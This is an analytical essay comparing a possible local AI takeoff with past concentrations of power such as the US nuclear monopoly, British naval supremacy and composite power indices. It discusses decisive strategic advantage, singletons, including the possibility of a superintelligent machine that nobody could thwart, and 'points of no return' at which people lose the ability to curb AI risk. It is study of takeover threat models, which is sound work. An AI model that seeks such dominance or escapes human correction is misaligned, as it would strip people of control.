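# Historical shares of power as benchmarks for a local AI takeoff

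## What is a local AI takeoff, and why compare it with past powers?

An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence improves very fast, from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one actor gets most of the gains and pulls far ahead of everyone else, while in a global takeoff many actors advance and none pulls far ahead. The leader in a local takeoff could be a country or a company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also allows for an extreme case in which a single person ends up with almost all the power in the world.

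Some officials already plan around the prospect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the first country to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) could attain global dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to build AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Other analysts doubt that building AGI first would bring dominance. Some of those cited in the paper expect countermeasures to weaken any AI-enabled attack on nuclear forces, and others expect spies to erase any lead.

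How fast a takeoff goes is separate from how local it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two ways to measure speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the time it takes to get from human-level to superintelligent AI. He calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth. In his slow takeoff, economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards. A fast or slow takeoff could have one leader or many, so *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats the growth rate and the distribution of capability as separate outcomes.

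The speed of a takeoff does affect how much of an advantage a given lead provides, though. If capability doubles once a year, a project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) reports his observation that leading projects in some historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Followers could usually survive leads of that length, but they might not in a fast enough takeoff.

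### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The usual term for an overwhelming lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Being able to destroy other countries is not enough, since domination may also require safety from every attack they could make now or later, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. The threshold also changes over time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. *Superintelligence* doesn't specify how long the domination must last, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage as an ability to secure one's preferred outcomes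 across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper treats the technical possibility of such an advantage as deeply uncertain.

An actor with that advantage might build a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could be good, bad or neutral. It could also arise without conquest, for instance if every advanced culture came to hold the same values. The relevant route for a local takeoff is that one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough and uses it to stop the others from catching up.

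Great capability does not guarantee an advantage of this kind. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies together outperform the rest of humanity. If different parties control the copies, there is no single strategist and so no strategic advantage, and she calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. Similarly, a large share of the world's output gives a government power only to the extent that it can direct that output.

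### The 2008 debate

The comparison with past powers goes back to an argument that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had on their blogs in late 2008. Their posts were collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help build better ones. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of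 builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have pulled ahead of the rest of the world, and his reason can be put as simple arithmetic. If a group produces a fraction $f$ of the progress it uses and raises its own productivity by a proportion $g$, its progress speeds up by only $fg$. A group that produces 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive speeds up by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation could easily hide. To pull ahead, a group has to produce most of what drives its progress itself.

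Yudkowsky wrote that computing never had a "Manhattan moment" when an edge in the technology gave one country military supremacy, as the atomic bomb briefly gave it to the United States. Molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom, might be different. A factory using it could make its own parts and solar cells, so it would have little need for the outside economy. But Yudkowsky noted that a country with self-copying machines would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing, and a week's lead might not be long enough.

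Hanson's reply, on November 29, was a post called "Total Tech Wars". Every new technology makes some people richer than others, so people can frame any of them as a war for total victory, and the framing can bring about the war. Anyone who thinks that AI really is different therefore owes an argument for why. Yudkowsky, who preferred the phrase "winner take all", answered in a comment with three possible cases:

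- **Smooth progress.** Even if participants keep their technology to themselves, no one ends up with everything.
- **Steep progress.** If participants hoard, one of them compounds its gains, pulls ahead and dominates the rest. If they share, even the foremost controls only a small fraction of the progress and cannot dominate.
- **Cliffs.** Progress comes in sudden jumps, or is hard to share. Participants may trade everything they learn up to some time $T$, and still one of them makes a further discovery at $T+1$ that gives it the option of taking over the world. A participant might also leave the sharing pact and win on private work.

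He thought nanotechnology probably belonged with steep progress and AI with the cliffs. Hanson's warning that a general expectation of war can produce one applies where progress is steep, because the outcome there depends on whether people share. It applies less at a cliff, where goodwill beforehand does not remove the option of war.

Two days earlier, Yudkowsky had sketched the reasons for placing AI there. Improvements in AI feed back into making AI more directly than improvements in other tools do. There was computing hardware that no one yet knew how to use well, so a new idea could bring gains at once. Single insights probably counted for more, which would widen the gaps between projects. AI systems with different designs would also have little to trade with each other.

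Some of this reflects the AI that people imagined in 2008. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale recalls that Yudkowsky and others then expected explicitly programmed systems, which would need no long training and could improve themselves within hours. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, need long and expensive training runs. If AI is built this way, pimpale expects a takeoff to last months to years at best. Several projects could take off at the same time, making it less likely that any one gets a massive lead. If that is right, AI is closer to the steep case than Yudkowsky supposed, and it matters a good deal whether the leaders share or hoard.

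On November 30 Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one in which, other things being equal, a local actor "tends to end up with the option of becoming" a singleton. Yudkowsky stressed the word "option". The definition leaves open whether the actor becomes a singleton and, if it does, how it treats other people.

Hanson was not satisfied, and explained in the comments that he had written "Total Tech Wars" partly to get Yudkowsky to place the idea "on a continuum with other familiar techs". He suggested ranking technological transitions by the variance in outcomes they produce among competitors, and held that first movers had gained less with farming and industry than in earlier transitions. He added that if "winner-take-all" meant having the option to become a singleton, they would need another term for the properties of a technology that lead to that option.

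This complaint seems fair, because Yudkowsky's definition identifies a winner-take-all technology by its result and so is hard to apply beforehand. People in the thread then argued over whether "total war" was a reasonable description of an AI project, and nobody drew the continuum.

### What a benchmark adds

Writers on AI still rely on phrases that need such a scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive strategic advantage may depend on being "sufficiently far ahead of competitors", and they illustrate this with an actor at capability level 30 whose rivals are at level 15. These numbers are placeholders, and no one has observed what advantage such a lead would give.

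A historical benchmark replaces the invented scale with one that has known outcomes. An analyst measures either a past power's share of a stated total, such as world output or warheads, or its lead, which is the time a follower needed to match what the leader could already do. The analyst then examines what the power gained from that share or lead. If a country once held some share of world output and still could not impose its will on its main rival, a forecast that AI will bring a company the same share does not by itself show that the company will rule the world.

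People already compare AI with past powers, sometimes without much care about which feature of the past they are using. Forethought calculates how many times Britain's share of world output multiplied during the Industrial Revolution, applies that multiple to the United States' share today, and finds it plausible that a lead in AI could raise that share above half. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the same period, when industrializing nations pulled ahead of the rest.

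History can also be evidence against a local takeoff. Christiano, in a guest passage in Grace's summary, observes that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. This spread is called diffusion, and it can happen through trade, copying, migration or spying. Christiano concludes that anyone who expects a small group to dominate through AI has to explain why AI is unusual. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

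Four precedents come up most naturally. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons from its first test on July 16, 1945 until the Soviet test of August 29, 1949. It also came out of the Second World War with an unusually large share of the world's economic output, while much of Europe and Japan lay in ruins. Britain industrialized first and for much of the nineteenth century made goods by methods that other countries were still learning. Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, controlled most American oil refining in the late nineteenth century, though it was a private firm and the government could make laws against it.

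None of these historical cases is equivalent to a local AI takeoff. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reports that researchers see serious differences between the two: AI is software, it advances at unprecedented speed, and private industry dominates it, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. A figure from 1945 or 1870 also reflects the conditions of its time, including how easily others could copy the leader and how well they could defend themselves.

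### Having, being able and choosing

Interpreting a precedent requires separating how much power the actor held, what it could have done with that power, and what it chose to do. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. It may have been unable to, in which case a monopoly of that size falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. But if it was able to and declined, the episode shows how one government behaved and sets no upper limit on what such a monopoly can do. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* holds that, at least in theory, Washington had the opportunity to create a singleton. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that killing millions of people outside of self-defense would have been politically unacceptable, and infers that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's values.

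Bostrom separates having an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale prefers to combine them, because a weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, gives the owner little advantage. For example, a terrorist group might see a disease engineered to kill everyone except a chosen few as a path to power, but it is not an option for a democracy. Pimpale therefore requires that an actor be able to stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development, and that it plausibly have the political will to do so.

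That makes sense for predicting what a particular government will do. It works badly for measuring past powers, because the same arsenal would count as decisive under one president and not under the next. Bostrom's usage avoids this problem, but it depends on ability, which is the hardest thing to establish. Historians can look up what a power held, within the limits of the statistics, and they can document what its leaders decided. But they have to reconstruct what it could have done from stockpiles, war plans and the strength of the other side.

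## What does a share measure, and what share has counted as dominance?

Writers usually measure a past power by its share of some total, and the choice of total can matter more than the percentage. For example, a country might produce 25% of world output, build 50% of the world's ships and own 100% of the world's long-range missiles. A writer could describe that country as one large economy among several, the leading shipbuilder or a monopolist, depending on which figure they pick.

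These shares also don't show how large each total is or how easily other countries could catch up. This country has a quarter of world output, so the others together produce three times as much. It builds as many ships as all of them combined, but if shipbuilding accounts for 2% of world output, half of the industry is worth only 1%. Its share of missiles would be 100% whether it had five or five thousand. Because the other countries have three quarters of world output, some of them could probably build missiles too, so the missile share might be the first to fall.

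### Shares and ratios

Even when everyone agrees on the total, the leader's share doesn't show how its rivals divide the rest. A leader with 40% could face three rivals with 35%, 15% and 10%, or six with 10% each.

| Measure | Three unequal rivals | Six equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of the total | 40% | 40% |
| Ratio to the second-placed actor | 1.14 | 4 |
| Ratio to the next two combined | 0.8 | 2 |
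| Ratio to all rivals combined | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is the same in both worlds because that ratio depends only on the leader's share. For a share $s$ it equals $s/(1-s)$, which reaches 1 at 50%, so people who ask whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world use 50% as the line. The ratio to the second-placed actor differs between the two worlds. In the first, one rival nearly matches the leader and might soon overtake it, while in the second, four rivals would have to act together to match the leader.

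So the right ratio depends on who would side with whom. Some of the other countries may be the leader's allies. If three of the six small countries in the second world join the leader, its side holds 70% against 30%, although its own share is the same as before.

### Thresholds for states

The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson set their threshold for dominance at half of the world's sea power. In *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Rasler and Thompson call a state a "global power" if it has at least 10% of the world's naval capability and uses it beyond its own region. With 50% or more, it becomes a "world power", a position they liken to a monopoly. Only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have qualified as world powers since 1494.

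The evidence is a count of warships over five centuries, and the criteria change as navies change. Until 1654 the count covers armed, state-owned sailing ships that could cross an ocean. After that it includes only large warships with a minimum number of guns, which rises from 30 to 60. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries it combines naval spending with ship counts, and after 1945 it covers aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines and the nuclear warheads carried at sea.

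Modelski and Thompson (1988), in *The Non-global Powers*, acknowledge that they had "definite expectations" about which states would qualify. The counts could have contradicted those expectations, so the test isn't circular. But the 50% line is a convention, and the counts give no reason to think a navy with a 52% share could do something a navy with 48% could not.

These leading sea powers also fell short of domination. Rasler and Thompson list five "global wars" since 1494, and the main challenger lost every time. But the leading sea power needed allies to win, and the Dutch and later the British lost first place to a partner in their own coalition. Another state usually had the strongest army in western Europe, and that state's share of land power tended to peak when the sea leader's share of sea power was declining.

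Power transition theory, a theory of why great powers go to war, uses the ratio of power between a dominant state and its challenger. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler treated two countries as equals once the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's gross national product. Among the leading contenders they examined, war broke out only when the two were at parity and one was overtaking the other. There were ten such cases, a small sample, and war broke out in five of them. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, tested the idea on minor powers as well and also found that war became more likely at parity, and when the challenger's military buildup outpaced the dominant state's.

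The 80% figure is a coding rule, and there is probably nothing special about that value. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009) used more than 571,000 observations of pairs of countries between 1821 and 2001. Measures that treated parity as a matter of degree better explained when wars began. Fast changes in relative power also raised the probability of war, and the rising state was often not the one that started it. If that carries over to AI, a leader's share in a given year may matter less than how quickly that share is changing.

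Another possible test is a two-to-one lead over the nearest competitor. Mandle (2025) describes a standard for hegemony that requires a state to have this lead on an index of wealth and sea power. Mandle distinguishes hegemony from "world leadership", which requires superior abilities but not necessarily such a wide margin.

Britain's government compared its navy with the next two combined, a measure that became known as the two-power standard. In 1889 it asked the House of Commons to authorize up to £21.5 million for new warships, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies* records the First Lord of the Admiralty, Lord George Hamilton, explaining that by 1894 the navy would equal any two foreign navies combined in fighting power. In December 1893, Hansard records a speaker calling this standard the minimum the country expected and naming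 France and Russia as the two navies to match.

The standard rested on forecasts of foreign shipbuilding and a judgment about which enemies might combine, not on a study of how large a navy had to be to win. Hansard shows that one member of Parliament had argued in December 1888 that the fleet's size should depend on what it had to protect. Supporters of the bill did mention the trade at stake, but one also hoped the program would show other countries "how impossible it is to compete with us" (Hansard, *Naval Defence Bill (No. 186)*). The competition continued, and four years later Parliament was debating the same comparison again.

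A critic in the debate of May 1889 objected that Britain already had the fleet it was being asked to buy. The critic quoted Hamilton's own figures for armored ships, which Hansard preserves and which make it possible to calculate several measures for the same navies:

| | March 1887 | April 1890 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 171,000 tons | 311,000 tons |
| France | 119,000 tons | 184,000 tons |
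| Italy | 41,000 tons | 100,000 tons |
| Russia | 26,000 tons | 73,000 tons |
| Britain's share of the four | 47.9% | 46.6% |
| Ratio to France | 1.44 | 1.69 |
| Ratio to France and Italy combined | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Ratio to all three combined | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Britain's share of the four navies fell slightly, while its lead over France grew a good deal. The same numbers could be used to argue that British sea power was rising or that it was slipping. On tonnage alone, Britain met the two-power standard in both years with less than half of the total. But tonnage is a rough guide to fighting power, because it counts an old ship the same as a new one of the same size.

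These thresholds were set for purposes other than testing for a decisive strategic advantage. Modelski and Thompson wanted to identify the leading sea power, Organski and Kugler wanted to explain wars, and the Admiralty wanted to be safe from an alliance. The percentages that American courts use for monopoly concern a company's share of one market. A leader could meet all of these thresholds and still be unable to impose its will on a determined rival.

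### Adding up a country's power

Ships and output are single yardsticks, and scholars have tried to combine several into one number. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars and states. It takes a country's share of the world total for six things and averages them:

$$\text{CINC} = \frac{1}{6}\,(\text{population} + \text{urban population} + \text{iron and steel} + \text{energy use} + \text{military spending} + \text{military personnel})$$

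If a country has 20% of the world's people, 15% of city dwellers, 10% of steel production, 10% of energy use, 5% of military spending and 12% of soldiers, its score is the average of those six shares, 12%.

Two of the CINC's six components count people directly, and large populations also make it easier to have large armies. In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley argued in "The Power of Nations" that this makes poor, populous countries look stronger than they are. Total GDP also overstates their strength, because both are gross measures, which count what a country has without deducting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. Qing China had a much larger economy than Britain when the Opium Wars began, but it lost them. The CINC also ranked the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1980s, shortly before the Soviet collapse.

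Beckley wanted to measure net resources, meaning what a country has left to use against others after covering its own costs. Since no one has good historical data on those costs, he multiplied GDP by GDP per head to roughly account for both size and efficiency. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 50 million who each produce $30,000. The first has the larger GDP, at $2 trillion against $1.5 trillion, but the second scores about 11 times higher on Beckley's measure.

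| | Populous country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| GDP per head | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 45 × 10¹⁵ |

The populous country is a third larger by GDP, but the rich one scores about 11 times higher on Beckley's measure.

Beckley tested the measures against disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years. His measure predicted the outcomes more accurately than the gross indicators did. It also improved the statistical fit of most of the recently published studies of international politics in which he tried it. Pomeroy and Beckley (2019), in *Correspondence*, continued the argument over how to measure power. Beckley's measure is more accurate on average but still gets some outcomes wrong. For example, the United States was far ahead of North Vietnam on all of these measures and did not win the war.

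The formula can also give a merged country a lower score than one of its parts, because GDP times GDP per head equals GDP squared divided by population. If the two countries in the example merged, their combined GDP of $3.5 trillion and population of 1.05 billion would give a score of about 12 × 10¹⁵, roughly a quarter of the rich country's score alone. It's hard to believe that gaining a billion people and $2 trillion of output would make a country that much weaker, though it might well have trouble governing them.

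AI would distort the formula further. If AI systems raised a country's output tenfold while its population stayed the same, its score would rise a hundredfold. The formula divides by population because people are expensive to support, but it doesn't subtract the cost of the chips and electricity that AI workers need. The CINC has the opposite weakness, since it has no component for computing. A country could build the world's best AI with little change in its score until the AI affected its energy use or military budget.

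Using any single index also means assuming that one kind of strength can substitute for another. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, reject this assumption for military power, because a navy's presence, firepower and mobility bring tradeoffs that other forces don't. This seems right to me as a general caution about the invented country above, whose missiles are not worth a fixed number of ships.

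### Can decisive events come before output moves?

Measures based on output also have a timing problem. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff relies on how fast the world economy doubles. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued against using GDP this way, because the decisive events may come before GDP changes much. He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI abilities would cause both that loss and faster growth, but different abilities might cause each, and each would have its own delay. Kokotajlo sees no strong reason to expect the two at the same time.

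Cost could separate them. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it worth the money as a strategist. Speed could also separate them. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that little of it reached the market. Kokotajlo doesn't consider these arguments conclusive and accepts that growth could come first.

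His historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850, so on this reading much of the conquest came before the growth.

One critic replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.09% and 0.18% for the world. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, while common estimates of the actual increase are nearer 50 times.

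Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world GDP, and said that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought. He still held that an observer of world output would have noticed a new trend only around 1700, when it was too late for the conquered to do much about it. The two sides' figures are not fully comparable, because the critic used population and Kokotajlo used output. Both series are also very uncertain this far back.

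Portugal may be a better example for Kokotajlo than either series. Rasler and Thompson date its time as the world power to 1516–1540, when it had only about a million people, well under 1% of the world's population. Its share of world output must have been tiny too, yet it had at least half of the naval capability in their count and used it to seize sea routes between Europe and Asia. Portugal's GDP would not have revealed this power, though its naval share overstates it, since its early footholds on the coasts of Africa and Asia were precarious.

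Another reader suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, since investors try to anticipate profits. Kokotajlo thought this was a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a very good one. He preferred to judge a takeoff by several conditions in the period before a point of no return, including whether smaller failures give warning and whether AI progress is spread across many projects or concentrated in a few. The last condition separates a global takeoff from a local one. Analysts can assess it from shares of compute or from how long followers need to catch up, without waiting for GDP figures.

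## What could the United States do with its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949?

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for a little over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its share of the world's nuclear weapons stayed at 100% throughout, but its stockpile grew from 2 bombs to 170. What it could have done with the monopoly therefore changed between 1946 and 1949, and people who argue about this often have different years in mind.

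Hardly anyone knew at the time how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

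### How many bombs there were

The official counts come from a 1990s Department of Energy release, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Some other counts are higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, lists about twice as many bombs for 1948. Explosive power below is in kilotons, each equal to a thousand tons of TNT.

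| Year | Official count | Gartner's count | Official total power (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9,530 |

The official figures are probably more reliable because they come from the government's own records, but even they may overstate the strength of the early arsenal. In early 1947 the stockpile seems to have held parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled.

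Most of the growth in both series comes at the end. The United States built 123 weapons in 1949, more than twice as many as in the previous four years combined. Some of them may have been built after the Soviet test, since the official table gives only annual figures.

These were also small arsenals by the standards of the later Cold War. The 170 bombs of 1949 had an average yield of about 25 kilotons, and their combined yield was less than a third of that of one hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

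### Getting a bomb to its target

A bomb was useful only if the United States could assemble it, fly it to the Soviet Union and find a target. Each step was a bottleneck for at least part of the period.

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's long-range bombers, took on the atomic mission in May 1946. Only one of its units, the 509th Composite Group in New Mexico, could then deliver an atomic weapon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command*. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 SAC was at half strength and had 22 bombers that could carry atomic weapons. The number rose to more than 120 by January 1949, according to Weapons and Warfare, a blog that draws on the historian Harry Borowski. By then SAC probably had more aircraft that could carry atomic bombs than the country had bombs.

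Assembly was slow. The armed forces had only two trained assembly teams in late 1947. Planners estimated that once a bomb had reached an overseas base, a team would need sixty hours to prepare it and load it into an aircraft, and more than a day for each bomb after that. At that pace, a single base would have taken over two weeks to load the 13 bombs the United States had in 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the weapons and would have had to hand them over first.

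The bombers of the time couldn't fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so they needed bases in places like England and Egypt, where the runways were poor. In 1948 the Cairo-Suez area had one runway long enough for a B-29, the standard heavy bomber, and planners weren't sure it would support one carrying an atomic bomb.

The alternative was to send bombers on one-way missions, since a B-29 could reach about 80% of the targets if it didn't have to return. In August 1947 Major General Earle Partridge, then the air force's head of operations, told colleagues that expending the crew, the bomb and the airplane together made economic sense. Crews were less enthusiastic, and in one squadron's office in the 509th, someone put up a poster of two airmen with long white beards, still waiting for rescue in the Ural Mountains.

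Crews also had little idea where to aim. According to Farquhar's *A Need to Know*, American aircraft could barely photograph the Soviet interior, because jets lacked the range and converted bombers lacked the speed and altitude to survive. SAC's fleet of reconnaissance and liaison aircraft shrank from 191 to 53 between March and December 1946. Intelligence officers relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers who had fought the Soviet Union, and much of what they learned was out of date. They had no agents inside the country before 1949, as Battle notes, although they had compiled a list of some 4,000 industrial targets there.

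Nobody knew how many bombers would reach their targets. In early 1950, a Pentagon evaluation group expected Strategic Air Command (SAC) to lose half its bombers in a daylight offensive or a third at night. Only 44% of SAC's aircraft had been ready for combat during 1949.

### What planners thought the bombs could achieve

Officers began to estimate how many bombs they needed within weeks of Japan's surrender. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought their first number excessive and said so in the War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945). The plans that followed still asked for more bombs than the country had. Battle gives these figures for three of them:

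| Plan | Planned use of atomic bombs | Official stockpile that year |
|---|---|---|
| Broiler (1947) | 34 bombs on 24 cities, seven of them on Moscow | 13 |
| Halfmoon (1948) | 70 bombs to destroy 72% of Soviet oil production, then further targets | 50 |
| Offtackle (1949) | 220 bombs on 104 cities in the first stage | 170 |

Secrecy explains some of the mismatch. Broiler's planners expected at least 100 bombs to be available, because until the end of 1947 few officers had access to the real numbers.

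The planners wanted so many bombs because they didn't think they could stop the Soviet army any other way. They estimated that the Soviet Union and its eastern European allies had 250 divisions, against fewer than 20 American and western European ones. Under Halfmoon, American troops in Germany would make a fighting retreat to the Rhine while the bombers attacked Soviet industry.

In October 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked for an evaluation of what the opening strike would do. A committee of six officers, two from each service, answered on May 12, 1949 in a study now usually called the Harmon Report, after its chairman, Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined the war plan then in force, Trojan, under which SAC would attack 70 Soviet cities in about thirty days. They expected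 the following:

- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40%. The loss would not be permanent, and oil refining would suffer most.
- Up to 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- The Soviet Union would not surrender because of the bombing alone, and its leaders would keep their hold on the population. Most people would resent the United States more and be readier to fight.
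- The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would weaken later, as fuel and equipment ran short.

The prediction about surrender is easier to believe because the Soviet Union had recently kept fighting Germany despite losing roughly 27 million people, about ten times the deaths the committee expected.

Harmon's committee assumed a typical aiming error of 3,000 feet. It also assumed that every bomb would reach its target area, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were studying the chances of delivery separately. If the later loss estimates are right, and if damage falls in proportion to the bombers lost on the way in, the 30 to 40% shrinks to between 15 and 27%. This adjustment is rough, because some bombers would be lost after dropping their bombs, and commanders could send more aircraft against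 the most important targets.

There are also reasons to adjust in the other direction. The Joint Chiefs accepted the damage figure but expected the speed of the destruction to delay Soviet recovery considerably. They called the psychological findings "informed opinions" on a controversial matter. The services were also competing for money, and the navy's chief, Admiral Louis Denfeld, had openly doubted that unescorted bombers could get through. Army and navy officers therefore had a motive to find limits to air power. Still, the chairman who signed the finding came from the air force, the service with the most to lose from it.

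Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and thought that using it early would greatly reduce Allied casualties in the rest of the war. They had a long war in mind. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, explains that under Offtackle the Allies expected to lose western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. Victory would depend on mobilizing an economy much larger than the Soviet one. Soviet planners in 1950 seem to have imagined much the same war, though the evidence is fragmentary.

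### Did the monopoly give the United States leverage?

A weapon that can't win a war by itself may still frighten an opponent into concessions. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, discouraging someone from doing something, from compellence, making them change what they are already doing. Compellence is usually harder, partly because the other side has to back down in public. From 1945 to 1949, the United States failed at compellence several times and may have succeeded at deterrence in some cases, though these successes are hard to confirm.

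American leaders expected the bomb to help them in diplomacy. In Holloway's judgment, Truman used it mainly to make Japan surrender, but he also believed that it would strengthen his position with Stalin. The first test came in September 1945, when the foreign ministers met in London to discuss the postwar settlement. Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he didn't stop stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. The Soviets became more stubborn. Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, and he called his policy of refusing to give ground "tenacity and steadfastness".

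The United States tried to negotiate an agreement through the Baruch Plan, which it presented at the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control the world's atomic materials, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. According to Dialogue Review, Stalin could see that countries friendly to Washington would outvote the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would also have had to stop its own program and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. History News Network describes the American position as international control that assumed the American monopoly would continue.

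The plan failed. Having the bomb was not enough to win Soviet consent to an arrangement that would have preserved the American monopoly. But Washington attached no threat to the offer, so the episode doesn't show what an ultimatum would have done.

The Soviet Union did most of what it wanted in eastern Europe while the United States alone had the bomb. It installed or backed communist governments in Poland, Hungary and elsewhere, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet army already occupied much of the region, and American leaders never made its withdrawal a condition of peace.

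The Berlin blockade was the most direct confrontation. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to the western sectors of the city, and the United States and Britain began to supply them by air. In July Truman sent B-29s to Europe. They looked like the aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Holloway reads the deployment as a signal that the United States would defend western Europe with nuclear weapons if it had to.

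Stalin lifted the blockade on May 12, 1949. The nuclear monopoly hadn't prevented the blockade, but it may have helped end it. Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, which would have been an easy way to stop the airlift but would have risked war. Stalin had other reasons to give up, though, because the airlift was working by then and a western embargo was hurting the Soviet zone of Germany.

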